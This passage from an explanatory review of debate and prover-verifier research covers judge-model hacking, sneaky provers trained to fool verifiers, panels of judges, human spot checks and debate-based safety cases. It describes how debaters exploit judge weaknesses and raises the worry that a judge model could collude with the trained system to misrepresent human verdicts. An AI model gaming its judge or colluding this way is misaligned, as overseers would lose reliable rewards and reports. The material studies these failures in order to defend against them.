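The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, without assigning it roles or checking its answers. This is closer to ordinary training against a judge model, except that they retrained the verifier on true answers after every round. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly. This finding also comes from a flawed pilot study.

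The game worked with verifiers whose initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth as much, training in the game was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

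Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to exploit. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers from each round, using three reward rules. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth of that power remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the later rounds. These verifiers had learned from labelled examples of earlier deceptions, an advantage the frozen judges in the debate experiments lacked.

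## Ways to keep the judge model tied to human verdicts

Radhakrishnan updated his judge during training, as did Kirchner and colleagues, and both used correct answers as labels. A developer won't have correct answers to the questions that debate is meant to settle, but people can still read the debates and rule on them, and the developer can use their rulings to correct the judge model.

### Retraining the judge on fresh verdicts

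After training the debaters for a while, the developer has people judge a random sample of their latest debates. The developer then fine-tunes the judge model on both the new and the older verdicts, and resumes training the debaters against the updated judge. Without the older verdicts, the judge might stop penalizing a trick that the debaters have dropped, and they could start using it again.

This procedure reduces imitation error by moving the judge's probability for each verdict closer to the share of people who would give that verdict. It doesn't reduce human error, so debaters still earn reward for false arguments that most readers accept. Retraining makes the verdicts less accurate in debates where the old judge was right and most people are wrong.

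It also matters which debates people judge. In the first invented game, both debaters end up using a pattern that sways only the model, which then rules for A, the side that is right, half the time. Suppose fresh verdicts correct the model's score for these debates to the human figure of 0.75 and change nothing else. Being right is then worth 0.5 instead of 0, so training rewards correct answers again. But both debaters keep using the pattern, because either would do worse by being the only one to return to evidence. The model would give A only 0.30 if A alone switched, and 0.95 if B alone did. People can't correct those scores from a sample of current debates, because it includes none in which only one debater uses the pattern. Matching the current debaters against earlier versions of themselves would produce some.

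One training iteration in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues took 10,016 verdicts. If people judged one debate in 20, at five minutes each, they would need about 42 hours per iteration, and training would have to wait for them. Michael and colleagues spent months collecting human-judged debates, limited by engineering capacity and annotator availability. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Another is biased judgment, which more verdicts would not fix.

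Discarding unsure verdicts might reduce human error. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who read debates were correct in 61.3 percent of all their verdicts, and in 75 percent of those they gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6 percent of verdicts met that threshold, so a developer would need to collect more than three times as many to get the same number of labels. Debaters could also learn to inspire confidence whether or not they are right, as the consultant in that study did without any training.

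Kenton and colleagues doubt that updating a reward model during training will keep working as models become more capable. They think debate has a better chance because it trains the model to help the judge, so the help can improve along with the model. Collecting fresh labels doesn't give people this help, so they will keep missing errors that are too subtle for them. The researchers state this opinion in one sentence and did not test it. A developer can also combine the two methods by showing the critic's objections to the people who supply fresh verdicts.

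### Panels of judges

A panel of judge models can be harder to fool than a single judge, because a speech that fools one may not fool another. If each of a debater's speeches has a 2 percent chance of fooling any given judge, the best of 64 versions will fool a single judge 73 percent of the time. It will fool a majority of three judges only 7 percent of the time if their weaknesses are unrelated, but still 73 percent of the time if they share the same weakness. The reward must also depend on the majority verdict. If it is the panel's average score instead, fooling one judge of three still brings a third of the reward for fooling all three.

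According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking, but predict that larger panels will not help if the judges share a bias. Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel on debates between models that had not trained against a judge. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The deliberation rows count the verdicts of individual judges (only the humans in mixed groups), and the voting rows count group decisions.

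| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| People, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |
| People, deliberating together | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| People, each deliberating with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 | – |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted votes | 52.5 | 55.3 | – |
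| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, deliberating | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| Seven judges from a mix of models, deliberating | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

The only significant gains in the table are those of the two human votes and the mixed panel's rise during deliberation.

Most of the gain in the human result came from reading the debate, so the result supports juries less strongly than it appears to. The researchers formed juries by grouping answers that people had given individually, and 61.3 percent of those answers were correct after the debate. Majority voting added about one percentage point, and weighting the votes by confidence added about three more. Human panels need several people per debate, which makes them too expensive to supply rewards, but they could label the debates used for retraining.

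No panel of copies of one model became significantly more accurate between the start and the end of the debate. This is partly due to the experiment's design, in which the prompts again gave each judge a true or a false general belief, and the majority held the false one on half of the panels. Voting could help only if the debate changed the judges' minds, but it mostly reinforced their beliefs. In panels of three copies, accuracy rose from 91.2 to 97.1 percent among judges with the true belief and fell from 10.9 to 3.9 percent among those with the false one. The vote therefore followed the belief given to the majority, and panels of seven copies did no better than panels of three. Because this is an extreme case of shared error, it is weak evidence about how well a panel averages out ordinary mistakes.

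Deliberation pushed the copies toward the majority's answer. In panels of three, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the majority. When the panel had to agree on a verdict, minority judges changed their answer 54 percent of the time and majority judges 5 percent, and accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Minority judges assigned the true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8 percent of the time, while those assigned the false belief switched to the right answer only 17.7 percent of the time.

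In mixed panels of seven, the pattern reversed, at 11.1 and 27.8 percent. The debate lowered these panels' accuracy by three points and deliberation then raised it by six, a net gain of only three. The mixed panels varied both the models and the demographic personas in the prompts, so either could explain the difference. Voting by mixed panels is closer to the simple argument for juries, but Carro and colleagues did not test it.

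A panel of judges that share a weakness can do worse than a single judge, even if they rule independently. Suppose each judge is right 90 percent of the time on ordinary debates and 40 percent of the time on debates that contain a particular trick. Replacing one judge with a majority vote of seven raises accuracy on ordinary debates to 99.7 percent but lowers it to 29 percent on debates with the trick. A test before training would favour the larger panel, and training would then teach the debaters to use the trick.

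### Spot checks during training

A developer can also use human verdicts to monitor the judge model without retraining it. At regular intervals, people rule on a random sample of the latest debates, and the developer compares their verdicts with the model's. The human verdicts must stay out of the model's training data, or the model will agree with them more than it agrees with people in general.

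Small changes in agreement between the judge model and people take many more debates to detect than large ones. If the two agree on 85 percent of debates at first, a check needs about 120 debates to reliably detect a fall to 70 percent, and about 900 to detect a fall to 80 percent. At five minutes per debate, the larger check takes 75 hours.

Agreement between the judge model and people can also fall because the debates have become more evenly matched. If 70 percent of people would side with A, a model that always picks the side most people favor will agree with a randomly chosen person 70 percent of the time. If 55 percent would, it will agree only 55 percent of the time. Having two people judge each debate distinguishes closer debates from a worse model, because closer debates also lower the two people's agreement with each other, in this example from 58 to about 50 percent. If the two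 people agree as often as before but the model agrees with them less, it has probably become worse at predicting human verdicts.

A second judge model takes little enough compute to run on every debate. Arnesen and colleagues compared two judges this way in their transfer test, and the same comparison can run throughout training. Together, the two gaps suggest where the debaters' gains come from.

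| Gap between judge and people | Gap between judge and second judge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Widens | Widens | Debaters are exploiting quirks of this judge |
| Widens | Steady | Debaters are exploiting a weakness that the models share and people do not |
| Steady | Widens | People and the judge may share an error, or the second judge may be following the debates less well |
| Steady | Steady | No sign of judge hacking, though all three may share an error |

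The choice of second judge affects the result. Zhou's trained model fooled Gemma more than it fooled Llama, so a developer who checked only with Gemma would have underestimated the problem. Detecting errors that people and both models share requires an answer key. Repeating an audit like the one Elasky and colleagues propose, on questions with known answers, would catch some of these errors.

How fast a judge's MCC falls may matter more than how high it is. When Kenton and colleagues included a rebuttal, their weakened judge supported nearly the same solver accuracy as their normal judge. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at a similar rate, so the researchers suggest that the rate of decline may determine how well accuracy holds up, although a lower MCC does slow learning.

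### How much human judgment one debate needs

New human verdicts would take less time if people had to check less of each debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and transcript combined, to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest debater does.

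Their main technique, cross-examination, follows the pattern of the 2023 protocol, in which Alice writes out every step and Bob names one as faulty. Here each step is a simple logical operation on two earlier values. If there are s steps, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which one Bob means, then the value of that step and its two inputs, for a total of

log₂ s + 3

or about 23 bits for a million steps. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge needs at least log₂ n, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

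According to the paper, around 20 queries are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. Its theorem shows only that the number grows in proportion to log n, by a multiple that depends on the problem. For a computation of n³ steps, the formula gives about 63 bits, which is still very few.

The result limits how much a person must read per debate but doesn't reduce the number of debates. If people could check a debate in 30 seconds instead of five minutes, the 10,016 verdicts of one training iteration would take 83 hours instead of 835. Whether real debates can be checked that quickly is unknown. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and their open problems include judges with opaque workings, such as language models, and queries about human values. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats human judgment as an oracle that answers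 yes or no, and its goal is to find protocols that consult the oracle as few times as possible.

The judge reads only the step that Bob chooses, so it must be right about that step. A dishonest Bob can look for one that the judge will get wrong. If the judge errs on one step in 10,000, it would be wrong about 100 of Alice's million steps, and Bob needs only one.

Kenton and colleagues tried to make the judge's task easier without adding a critic by having the solver write short, numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and later fell faster. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions also led to faster judge hacking. Neither experiment tests cross-examination, because no opponent directed the judge to a particular step. Their debates did include an opponent, but the judge had to rule on the final answer, so it might still have had to solve the problem itself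 after finding a flawed step. In cross-examination, a single bad step decides the verdict.

### What a safety case asks of the judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an agent that does research inside an AI company. Debate training is supposed to make the agent's answers correct nearly all the time. The sketch uses the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues as its example, with a simulated human judge deciding the debates.

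The argument requires a limit on the systematic error of human rulings compared with reality, and another on the systematic error of simulated rulings compared with human ones. These limits add up, so if people are off by at most five points on a debate and the simulation differs from them by at most three, the judge's score is off by at most eight. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training.

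Buhl and colleagues would use trial debates to support the limit on human error. In mathematics, researchers can compare people's rulings with known answers, and elsewhere they can check whether the rulings look reasonable and avoid known biases. But results from mathematics may not carry over, people may have biases that nobody has identified, and nobody knows how small the error must be. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest giving judges better tools and letting debaters block types of claims on which people tend to be wrong. Unlike retraining on human verdicts, these measures could reduce human error.

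Their main worry about the simulation is that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Tests showing that the judge is incapable of such deception would be evidence against this. But an honest judge can still be fooled, as the Llama judge was by the Qwen critic, so a developer would also need to spot-check debates from late in training.

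The sketch continues debate training after deployment, using debates to evaluate every answer and action and regularly retraining the agent with the same reward function. This counters changes in the agent's behaviour, but a judge that stays fixed keeps its errors. The agent's finished research paper must also pass several debates in a row. If a judge has an independent 20 percent chance of missing a false claim in each debate, the claim has only a 0.03 percent chance of passing five in a row, but a claim that exploits a systematic error could pass all five. Because developers cannot tell where the reward signal fails, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and they restrict the argument to settings in which a few errors cannot cause a disaster.

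Correct rulings on individual subclaims are not enough, because a debater could use a term in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim could not notice. Prover-estimator debate does not prevent this.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind today. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to the approach more broadly, because alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after it has been developed. Safety-critical industries instead use safety cases throughout a system's life to anticipate hazards. For a judge model, following those industries' practice would mean deciding before training how far its verdicts may drift from human ones and how large a gap should stop the run.
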